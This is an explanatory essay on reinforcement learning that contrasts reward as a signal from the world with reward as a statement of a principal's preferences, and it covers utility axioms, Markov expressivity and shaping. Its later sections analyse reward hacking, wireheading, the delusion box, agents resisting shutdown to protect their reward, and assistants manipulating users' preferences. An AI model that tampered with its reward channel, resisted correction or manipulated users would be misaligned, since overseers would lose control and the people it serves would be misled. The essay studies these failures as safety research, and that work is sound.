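# Reward as a statement of someone's preferences and reward as a signal from the world

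## Two readings of the same number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number, the reward, over time. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots, industrial controllers and language models. People arrange for good results to bring high rewards and bad results to bring low ones. A learning algorithm then shifts the system's behavior toward whatever has brought high rewards before, without anyone telling the system which action was right in which situation.

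Researchers understand this number in two ways. On the signal reading, the reward is a quantity the system receives from its surroundings, and the system's whole goal is to collect as much of it as possible. On the preference reading, the reward is a statement of which outcomes the principal (the person or group on whose behalf the system acts) prefers, and a number received at a given moment is at best a measure of how well the situation meets those preferences. In most textbook cases the two readings lead to the same behavior, so researchers have used the word "reward" for both. The readings lead to different behavior once a system can get the number without bringing about the preferred outcome.

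### A chess-playing agent

Sutton and Barto set out the standard vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. In a program that learns to play chess, the agent is the part that chooses moves. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, here the board, the rules, the opponent and whatever keeps the score. At each time step t, the agent receives the state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ, a legal move. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁, the position after the opponent's reply. The state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future, so in chess it includes castling rights as well as the pieces on the board. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move that leaves the game unfinished.

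A problem that has this structure is called a Markov decision process. A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), describes the environment by giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. The function treats the reward, like the new state, as something the environment produces. To that extent, the notation favors reading reward as a signal from the world.

A policy, π, is the agent's way of playing, a rule that assigns probabilities to the available moves in each state. The return is what the agent tries to make large, the sum of the rewards still to come:

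Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. The value function vπ(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows policy π. With γ = 1, the return from any point in a chess game is the final result, so the value of a position is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A position from which the agent wins 60 percent of its games, draws 30 percent and loses 10 percent has a value of 0.5.

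Reward and value are easy to confuse. Suppose one chess move captures the opponent's queen but leads to a position worth −0.2, while a quiet pawn move leads to a position worth 0.4. Both moves bring a reward of 0, but an agent that compares values chooses the pawn move.

With a discount rate of γ = 0.99, a certain win on the fortieth move from now is worth about 0.68. A 75 percent chance of winning on the next move, with a draw otherwise, is worth 0.75, so the agent takes the gamble. Whoever sets γ therefore helps decide, perhaps without meaning to, which games count as better than others.

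### Both readings in one chapter

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, even if it is in the same physical body. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore outside the agent, and so are an animal's muscles. In section 3.1 they also place the computation of reward outside the agent. They grant that it presumably happens inside the body, but they count it as external because it "defines the task facing the agent", so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. The agent may know exactly how its rewards are computed and still face a hard problem, much as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it. The passage doesn't mention a principal whose preferences the reward might express. It describes only an agent, a source of numbers and a rule that keeps them separate, which is enough to read reward as a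 signal from the world.

Section 3.2 also begins with the goal of maximizing the total reward received, and then turns to the designer, who must choose rewards so that an agent maximizing them also achieves what the designer wants. The section describes the reward signal as "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". In chess, the designer should therefore reward the agent for winning and not for taking pieces or holding the center, since the agent might otherwise learn to take pieces even when that loses the game.

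One of the chapter's exercises illustrates the same idea. A designer gives a maze-running robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and finds that it never gets better at escaping. Every run that ends in escape has a return of 1, however long it took, so the reward doesn't favor faster escapes. Sutton and Barto ask whether the designer has effectively communicated the aim. A reward of −1 for every step before escape would have communicated it.

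The two passages do not contradict each other. The agent treats the number as its goal, and the designer treats it as a message. If the designer chose a good rule for setting the number, the agent will act the same way whether it pursues the number or follows the message. Neither passage covers what happens if the rule is good but the number later goes wrong for some other reason.

The reward hypothesis links the two passages. It claims that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum, over time, of a single number that an agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces the hypothesis to Richard Sutton in 2004 and works out which preferences it covers, since it does not hold for all of them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the assumptions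 that have shaped the field.

Bowling and colleagues point out that the word "received" in the hypothesis is ambiguous. The agent might observe the number or compute it from its observations, which they call the case of subjective goals. Or an outside observer might supply the number through a separate channel, which they call the case of objective goals. With objective goals, the preferences can belong to a designer rather than to the agent.

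### Four things that people call reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment to separate two questions. Alice has a task in mind and wants Bob, a learning agent, to carry it out. The first question is what the task is, and the second is what signal Alice can use to convey it. Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as an answer to the second question, which leaves Alice free to think of the task however she likes, for example as a set of acceptable behaviors or as a ranking of possible courses of events.

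That separates what a principal wants from the rule that expresses it. "Reward" can also refer to two physical things, the mechanism that computes the number and the number the agent receives. The table compares all four for the chess program and for a bioreactor, another of Sutton and Barto's examples. The bioreactor is a vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces a useful chemical. An agent sets the temperature and stirring rate, and its reward is a running measure of how fast the chemical is produced. Some of the bioreactor's details are illustrative.

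| What "reward" can mean | Chess simulator | Bioreactor |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's preference ordering | A win over a draw, a draw over a loss | More of the chemical, of good quality, at a tolerable cost |
| The function written to express it | +1, 0 or −1 by result | The rate of production |
| The physical process that computes it | Code that inspects the stored board | A sensor in the vat, its wiring and some code |
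| The number that arrives, or reward signal | +1 at the end of a won game | 4.2 at noon |

Even in chess, the ordering of results does not determine the reward function. Preferring a win to a draw and a draw to a loss leaves open how much better each result is than the next. The numbers +1, 0 and −1 make a sure draw exactly as good as an even chance of winning or losing. A player who must win the last round to take a tournament would prefer the gamble, though they order the results the same way. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward shifts all values equally, so it doesn't affect the choice of policy. Chess games do end, so a bonus of +1 for every move would make long games attractive.

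In a simulator, the rest of the chain has almost no gaps. The game's state is data in the program's memory, and the code that checks for checkmate reads those data directly, without an instrument that could err. The agent can only make legal moves, and no legal move alters the scoring code or the variable that holds the result. If the principal values results exactly as the numbers imply, all four senses pick out the same thing. Much research takes place under such conditions. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, observes that the reward signal most often comes from a function that a person has explicitly programmed. The written function and the process that computes it are then a single piece of code, so it takes some effort to see them as two things.

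In the bioreactor, errors can enter at every step between what the operators want and the reward the agent receives. The operators may care about purity, which the production rate leaves out. The sensor may drift, or respond to a by-product as well as to the chemical. The reading may arrive late, or a wiring fault may replace it. The intended reward function is the rule that captures what the principal wants, and the implemented reward function is the rule that the physical process follows. The two can differ because the designer used poor judgment in writing the rule down, or because the machinery departs from what the designer wrote. The agent's own actions may also widen the gap. If high temperatures make the sensor read high, heating the vat raises the reward signal whether or not it yields more of the chemical. Wireheading, in which an agent takes control of whatever measures or delivers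 its reward, is the extreme case.

Designers sometimes deliberately choose a reward that doesn't match their preferences. Abel and colleagues note an older distinction between reward that defines a task and reward that serves as "bread crumbs", which is extra reward that helps an agent learn the task faster. A designer who gives a robot a small reward for approaching a door may not want the robot near the door, so that reward would be false if read as a statement of the designer's preferences.

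### Where the number arises and what it means

The source of a reward number, whether a sensor or a person, does not determine whether the number is a signal from the world or a statement of someone's preferences. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) gives a toy list of what an environment might send an agent: "cold" with a reward of 0.0, "warm" with 1.0, "hot" with 0.3 and "roasting" with 0.0. A thermometer could produce the whole list, but nothing about temperature makes warm better than hot. The ranking comes from someone who likes warm rooms, and once that person has set the scale, each reading reports how well the room suits them.

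A human reaction can just as easily be a bare signal. Sutton and Barto suggest giving a can-collecting robot a negative reward when somebody yells at it. The robot can avoid that penalty by driving more carefully or by working where nobody can see it. On the signal reading, these options are equally good if they prevent equally many penalties and reduce the robot's other rewards equally. On the preference reading, the yell is evidence that something has gone wrong, so working unseen doesn't help if the robot still scratches the furniture.

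Abel and colleagues also cite a finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that the rewards people give tend to depend on the agent's whole policy, not only on its current state. A reward function defined only on states leaves this out. For example, a trainer may praise a beginner's clumsy attempt but withhold praise for the same attempt a week later. An agent that takes each rating as a fixed measure of the act would misread both ratings.

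Where reward is located is itself disputed. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, argues that it belongs inside the agent, an argument the blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* credits to him and Hadi Vafaii. They argue that no living thing has direct access to its environment. A brain receives electrical impulses from other neurons and infers from them what is out there; photons exist, but the brain constructs color. Nature also has no channel that delivers finished rewards. An animal has to work out from changes in the world whether things have gone well, so a faithful model would place the reward mechanism in the agent, contrary to the textbook's explicit rule.

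Legg and Hutter had made much the same point in 2006. Strictly speaking, they wrote, reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment", and a universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. They asked whether reward should therefore be part of the agent, but noted that if the agent had complete control over its rewards, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum forever. Humans cannot easily do this, they added, except with drugs that interfere with pleasure and pain. They thought the most accurate picture has three parts, an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For convenience, they treated the goal system as part of the environment.

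Goldberg's proposal limits the reward to what the agent perceives or infers, because the agent computes it. This limit doesn't matter in chess, where the agent can see the whole board. But a household robot that cannot see a hairline crack in a vase cannot lower its own reward for it, whereas an owner who sees the crack could. Abel and colleagues allow for this asymmetry, noting that Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive. The proposal also separates goals from surroundings, so two agents in the same room can have different rewards, as two animals do.

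Moving the reward mechanism inside the agent leaves much else unchanged. Sutton and Barto already accept that the computation takes place inside the body, and their boundary marks the limit of the agent's control. If the part that learns and chooses still cannot rewrite the mechanism, their picture is the same except that the word "agent" covers more of it. The mathematics also changes little. Bowling and colleagues prove their main result for rewards that the agent can compute from its own observations, then extend it to preferences held by an outside designer. The move doesn't decide between the two readings either. An agent with an internal reward mechanism might choose actions to make that mechanism's output high, or it might use the mechanism to judge which states of the world to bring about.

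It also leaves open what the mechanism should reward. Engineers have long built agents that compute some of their own reward, usually from surprise, meaning the error in an agent's predictions of what it will sense next. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* argues that this is a poor model of human curiosity. The night sky is among the most predictable sights, so an agent rewarded for surprise would soon lose interest in it, yet people have studied it for millennia.

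## When preferences can be written as rewards

On the preference reading, a reward function represents what a principal prefers. It can represent only some preference orderings, because it assigns a number to each step and the agent adds the numbers up. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number per outcome can represent someone's preferences. Reinforcement learning researchers have since worked out the further conditions needed to split that number into rewards for single steps.

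### From a ranking to a utility function

As the chess example showed, a bare ranking of outcomes doesn't determine the numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern closed this gap by having the principal rank gambles over outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. They placed four conditions, or axioms, on the ranking:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the principal prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
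- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the principal prefers A to B, they also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A principal's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as the principal does. The principal's break-even points determine the utilities. Suppose the chess player who must win the last round finds a sure draw exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of winning and a 70 percent chance of losing. If a win has utility 1 and a loss 0, a draw has utility 0.3. Only the zero point and unit of the scale can be chosen freely, so on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for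 a win, the draw has utility −0.4. A program that plays for this person should therefore receive a reward of −0.4 for a draw, not 0.

### The condition on time

In a task with many steps, an outcome is a whole history, the sequence of everything the agent observed and did. The four axioms give each history a utility. A designer could always turn these utilities into rewards by making the reward at each step equal to the change in the utility of the history so far. But computing that reward might require remembering the whole history, whereas a Markov reward, the usual kind, depends only on the latest step.

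Bowling and colleagues prove that one more axiom is exactly what Markov rewards need. They call it temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, let A and B be two ways things might go afterwards, and write t·A for the step followed by A. Put in terms of utility, the axiom is:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Placing t before both continuations multiplies the gap between them by γ(t), a factor between 0 and 1 that is the same for every A and B. If γ(t) is 1 and two histories are equally likely, the principal doesn't mind which one comes after t, even if one is far better than the other.

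The reward function follows in one move. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. Then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Applying the same rule to A, and to what follows, gives the utility of a history as

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

This is the familiar return, except that each step has its own discount. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and γ = 1 throughout gives an undiscounted sum of rewards. If γ = 0 at some step, rewards after that step don't count, as at the end of a game. The preferences determine which of these applies.

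Two earlier papers reached similar results in different ways. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, because a finished history doesn't show the risks the agent took. An agent that drove past a cliff edge and survived may have a bad policy despite its good history. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) ranks finite histories and adds successively stronger axioms, which yield successively simpler returns.

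| Work | Condition added to the four axioms | Value of a step and what follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Plans stay consistent over time, unrealizable actions don't matter, and the distant future fades | Reward plus a positive multiple of the future, sometimes above 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Memorylessness: the past doesn't affect how the principal ranks possible futures | Reward plus any positive multiple of the future |
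| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Additivity, under which the principal can judge each part of a history separately | Reward plus the future, undiscounted |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Path-obliviousness: only the start and end states matter | The end state's score minus the start state's |
| Bowling and colleagues | Temporal γ-indifference | Reward plus a multiple of the future between 0 and 1 |

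Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom without the upper limit of 1 on γ, and that additivity is equivalent to that axiom with γ fixed at 1. Researchers still disagree about whether a step may make later events count for more. Earlier economists ruled this out because repeating such a step forever would make utilities grow without bound. Pitis answers that the task may not allow endless repetition, just as a chess player cannot move a pawn to e4 on every turn.

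Pitis also gives an example in which a constant discount ranks policies incorrectly. A walker follows a cliff forever along a low, a middle or a high path, worth 100, 0 and 50, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis also assigns values to several routes that include jumps. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the other routes give two of the level paths values of −30 and −20, which reverses their intended order. Every constant discount below 1 produces the same reversal. Yet for any such discount, some reward function gets the best policy and its value exactly right, so the errors affect only how inferior policies compare with one another. These errors still matter in practice, because an agent that is still learning, or can't find the best policy, must choose among inferior ones.

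### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a reward can express, and they give a counterexample with two states and two actions. The agent must take a different action in each state, and either pairing is acceptable. Suppose a robot visits a patient every morning and evening, and at each visit it gives a pill or withholds it. The patient needs exactly one pill a day. The robot's state records only whether it is morning or evening.

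A Markov reward function for this task consists of four numbers. Let m₁ be the reward for giving a pill in the morning and m₀ the reward for withholding it, and let e₁ and e₀ be the same for the evening, with any discount already included. The four possible days have these returns:

| Morning | Evening | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | Withhold | m₁ + e₀ | Yes |
| Withhold | Give | m₀ + e₁ | Yes |
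| Give | Give | m₁ + e₁ | No |
| Withhold | Withhold | m₀ + e₀ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable days add up to m₁ + m₀ + e₁ + e₀, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable days. If each acceptable day had a higher return than each unacceptable one, the first total would exceed the second. The totals are equal, so no choice of rewards works. Changing the discount doesn't help, since it only rescales e₁ and e₀.

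The patient's wishes are coherent, but withholding the pill in the evening is better only if the patient had one that morning, and otherwise giving it is better. Temporal γ-indifference rules out this reversal, because multiplying a positive gap by a factor of zero or more can't make it negative. The designer can solve the problem by having the state record whether the patient has had a pill. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for a first pill and −1 for a second, so that without discounting both acceptable days return 1 and both unacceptable days return 0. Whether a preference can be written as a Markov reward therefore depends on what the designer puts into the state, as well as on the preference.

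Tasks that no reward function can express are common. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each variation of the experiment. They checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. In nearly every variation, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function expresses it in both. This complicates the view of reward as a statement of preferences, since a principal who wants the same thing in both environments may need a different reward function for each.

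Their other counterexample is a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, since the two policies lead to identical histories. That assumption seems right for most tasks. But someone might care what a security robot would have done to an intruder who never came, and no reward for actual events can express that preference.

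Using several numbers instead of one removes some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considered only single-number rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can capture any set of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. In the pill example, one component could check that the patient gets at least one dose a day and another that they get at most one.

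### Different signals that state the same preference

If one reward function expresses a preference ordering, so do others. For example, multiplying every reward by 3 multiplies every return by 3 and leaves every comparison between policies unchanged, so the size of a reward means nothing by itself.

Potential-based shaping changes the rewards more drastically. Abel and colleagues credit it to Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who asked in 1999 which additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

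F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In an example with three states, A is the start and C is the end. The agent can go straight from A to C for a reward of 8, or through B for a reward of 0 on the first move and 10 on the second. γ is 0.9, and the potentials are Φ(A) = 4, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(C) = 0.

| Move | Original reward | F | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 | 5 |
| B to C | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
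| A to C | 8 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | 4 |

With the original rewards, the route through B returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the direct route returns 8. With the shaped rewards, the route through B returns 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 and the direct route returns 4. Both returns fall by 4, the potential of the starting state, so the route through B is still better by 1. This happens with any potentials, because each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain, and the last is 0 here.

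An agent with the original rewards gets nothing for reaching B and 10 for finishing, while an agent with the shaped rewards gets 5 for reaching B and nothing for finishing. Both sets of rewards express the same preferences, because preferences are expressed by comparing whole returns, and the two sets agree on those comparisons. Someone who took each number as a measure of how good that moment was would wrongly conclude that the two principals wanted different things. Anyone trying to recover a principal's reward function from behavior faces the same ambiguity.

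This is consistent with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, in which the reward function is unique apart from its scale, because their principal ranks all finite histories, including unfinished ones. If the agent stops at B, its total with the original rewards is 0, worse than the 8 for the direct route. With the shaped rewards its total is 5, better than the direct route's 4. Shaping preserves the ranking of completed runs from a given start, which is usually all that a designer cares about, but it can change the ranking of interrupted runs.

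### When a false statement works better

A designer may be able to write down a preference exactly and still do better with a different reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward function that an agent learns from and a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole life by the standard that finally matters. In nature, fitness corresponds to reproductive success, and for an artificial agent it can be whatever the designer wants. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function r* that leads to the highest expected fitness:

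r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that results when a particular agent learns from r over its lifetime in an environment drawn at random from some range. An agent that could always find and follow the best policy would do as well with the designer's own objective as with any other reward. Real agents have limited memory, foresight and time, and a reward that differs from the designer's objective can compensate for these limits.

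Suppose a delivery robot can take the stairs or a longer corridor. Its designer values a delivery by the stairs at 10, a delivery by the corridor at 8 and a fall at −50. The robot falls on the stairs one time in five, but its planning software treats every movement as certain to succeed. If the designer uses these values as rewards, the software scores the stairs at 10 and the corridor at 8, so the robot takes the stairs, which are worth an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 to the designer. If the designer adds a penalty of 5 for using the stairs, their score drops to 5 and the robot takes the corridor, which is worth 8 to the designer.

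The designer doesn't object to stairs themselves, so the penalty misstates the designer's preferences. It isn't potential-based shaping either, because it lowers the return of one route but not the other. The penalty also depends on the robot's particular weakness. If engineers improve the robot so that it plans accurately and falls only once in a hundred trips, the stairs are worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4 to the designer, but the old penalty still makes the robot take the corridor.

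Singh and colleagues think evolution has solved a problem of this kind. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Evolution probably made exploration rewarding in itself because it helped their ancestors reproduce. In two computational experiments, Singh and colleagues searched for the reward functions that gave simulated agents the highest fitness. The search produced rewards for activities pursued for their own sake as well as rewards for specific useful results. Singh and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reward differ only in how directly the rewarded behavior contributes to fitness.

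An observer who sees only the reward function can't tell whether a term in it expresses something the designer wants or compensates for something the agent does badly.

### Preferences with gaps

All of these theorems assume that the principal's preferences satisfy the axioms, which critics doubt. Completeness is the axiom they criticize most. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, and may not find them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly larger salary abroad would settle the choice, but it may well not. The paper calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. Giving each option a single utility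 number can't represent a gap, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues make the same complaint about values such as happiness and justice. They add that independence rules out some attitudes to risk, as a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais illustrates. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Both options in the first choice include an 89 percent chance of $1 million, and replacing it with an 89 percent chance of nothing gives the second choice. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11 percent chance of $1 million too.

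Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages also break independence. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service that uses at most 10 units of energy a day on average. It prefers a slow plan that uses 10 units to a fast plan that uses 14. Now suppose it follows one of these plans on half of its days and a third plan, which uses 6 units, on the other half. The average is 8 units with the slow plan and 10 with the fast plan. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with the fast plan.

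An agent doesn't need complete preferences to avoid being exploited. Defenders of completeness have argued that it does, because an agent that finds B incomparable both with A and with a slightly worse version of A might trade A for B and then B for the worse version. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who replies that the agent can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. This rule prevents the loss without requiring the agent to rank B against either version of A.

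A better reply is to accept that people's preferences have gaps and ask how much harm a reward function does by filling them. An agent must act even where its principal has no preference, and a utility function can often preserve every comparison the principal does make while adding arbitrary ones elsewhere. These additions do little damage in narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept scalar rewards for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. The additions become dangerous when an agent has wide influence. An adviser whose reward function ranks one career slightly above another might steer thousands of people toward it, though none of them had a preference between the two.

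Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are the wrong target, because people construct them from reasons and values and revise them as they learn and as their circumstances change. They say an assistant should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through dealing with AI systems, so a system could satisfy its users by changing what they want. Rewards can encourage this if they depend on the user's current instruction and the assistant maximizes their total over time, because the assistant then gains by persuading the user to ask for something easier.

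The theorems leave room for an answer because they don't specify where the ranking comes from. A principal could rank histories by how well an assistant kept to its role, and put those involving manipulation near the bottom. Bowling and colleagues make the related point that a goal is distinct from what people do in pursuit of it, so irrational behavior doesn't prove that the goal breaks the axioms. But ranking histories in which one's own values change requires deciding which changes would be improvements and which would be corruption. Few people have a settled view on that, so the ranking is likely to have gaps in the cases where a persuasive system could do the most harm.

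## Maximizing the number received or the state of the world

Even if a designer writes down a reward function that perfectly represents a principal's preferences, the designer still has to decide how the agent will use it. The agent could try to receive high numbers from the function, or it could use the function to judge which states of the world to bring about.

### Two value functions

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem to a single action a that leads to a state s. A principal with utility function u looks at the state and issues the reward u(s). The agent's sensors, which are part of the state, turn this reward into the number r that the agent receives. r equals u(s) if the sensors work, but if the agent has rewired them to output 1, r is 1 whatever the principal issued.

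Let B(s | a) be the probability, by the agent's own beliefs, that action a leads to state s, and let B(r | s) be the probability that it receives r in that state. The two agents then assign these values to an action:

Reward maximizer: V(a) = sum over s and r of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

Utility maximizer: V(a) = sum over s of B(s | a) × u(s)

With working sensors, the only possible r in state s is u(s), so the two formulas give the same result. But suppose a chess agent can either play on, with the 60 percent chance of a win and 10 percent chance of a loss from the earlier example, or neglect the game and tamper with its sensor. Tampering loses the game for certain, but the sensor will report a win 95 percent of the time and a loss otherwise. Playing on is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to both the reward maximizer and the utility maximizer. Tampering is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 to the reward maximizer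 and −1 to the utility maximizer.

The two agents agree on the facts. The utility maximizer can be just as sure as the other agent that a rewired sensor would report a win, but r doesn't appear in its formula, so the report doesn't affect its choice.

Wireheading is named after an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a bar to send current through a wire into the reward center of their brains. The rats neglected eating in order to press it. Reward hacking means exploiting any flaw in a reward, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as a special case of it. In the bioreactor, producing an impure chemical quickly is reward hacking but not wireheading, because it exploits a poor choice of what to measure. Heating the sensor is wireheading because it interferes with the measurement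 itself.

### The delusion box

Agents without a reward signal can do something very similar. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) compared four agents with different goals. All four were variations on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it, but theorists can use it to study what a goal leads to when the agent's intelligence is unlimited.

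Ring and Orseau's argument rests on five premises:

- Everything the agent observes first passes through a device called the delusion box.
- Each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the environment and a program for the box. The program can turn any observation into any other, though at the start it changes nothing.
- The environment behind the box has no access to this program.
- The agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists.
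- Nothing can alter or destroy the agent, so it risks nothing by using the box.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What the box can supply | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The rewards contained in its observations | A constant reward of 1, the maximum | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Early arrival at a goal, judged from its observations | The shortest series of observations that counts as arrival | Yes |
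| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | A series it can always predict | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Almost nothing | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let p be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box brings an average of at least p, since it yields 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone brings at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

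p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box has to be 67 percent sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.9 has to be 91 percent sure. The required confidence rises with the average, but enough exploration can make the agent confident enough as long as its average without the box is below 1. According to the online reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

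The goal-seeking agent can need far less confidence to use the box, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps in the environment but might take only three observations from the box, the agent uses the box once the probability that those observations count as reaching the goal exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8 percent.

The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show something simple, because a complex environment would cause prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent gains only from observations that rule out possible environments. The box shows only what the agent programmed it to show, so the agent would learn nothing more about the environment behind it. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally and don't present them as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already predicts its environment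 correctly, and they expect the learning version to act similarly.

The goal-seeking agent has the same problem without a reward signal, because its goal is a test applied to its own observations, which the box controls. Replacing reward with another score for the agent's experience is therefore not enough. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions that assign a number to each history of actions and observations. Some functions in this class would lead an agent to use the box and others would not, depending on how they score a history in which the agent reprogrammed its own senses.

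Ring and Orseau then drop the premise that nothing can alter the agent. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the agent's program with a passive one whose reward is always 0. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can guarantee itself full reward for as long as its program survives, so its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. This is a reason to doubt that a wireheaded agent would sit quietly and do no harm, because anyone who might switch it off or repair it threatens its reward.

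### Who makes the mistake

If reward is a signal from the world, wireheading counts as success, because the chess agent with the rewired sensor receives the maximum reward. Ring and Orseau write, "From the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job".

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need a false belief to be "deluded." It can replace only the reward in each observation, so it can still see that it has lost the game. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do blind themselves, because they have to overwrite the rest of what they observe, but they too choose to do so based on accurate beliefs about what the box will do.

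Sutton and Barto's rule that the computation of reward lies outside the agent's control is for designers deciding where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. It does not constrain the agent, because the formula for the reward maximizer contains no term for staying within that boundary. If an agent can wirehead by reaching its sensor, the designer drew the boundary in the wrong place.

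Calling wireheading an error requires some other standard, and for an artificial agent that standard comes from a principal. Africa and Ting's definition depends on a principal because it contrasts manipulating the measurement with pursuing the objectives that rewards "are meant to incentivize". Without that contrast, wireheading would be hard to distinguish from maintenance. If the bioreactor's sensor is dirty and reads too low, an agent that cleans it interferes with the process that produces its reward, and its rewards go up. The operators would call this a repair because the readings now match the quantity they care about. An agent that heats the sensor also gets higher readings, but this is a fault only because it goes against the operators' purpose.

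Rats are a harder case, because no one designed them. But starving at the bar is bad for a rat because it has other needs, while a pure reward maximizer has no other needs that wireheading could frustrate. People also seem to care about more than their experiences. The philosopher Robert Nozick tested this in 1974 by asking whether we would enter a machine that supplied pleasant illusions, which someone could refuse to do even if they believed the machine worked. Everitt and Hutter note that a reward maximizer would enter and a utility maximizer would not.

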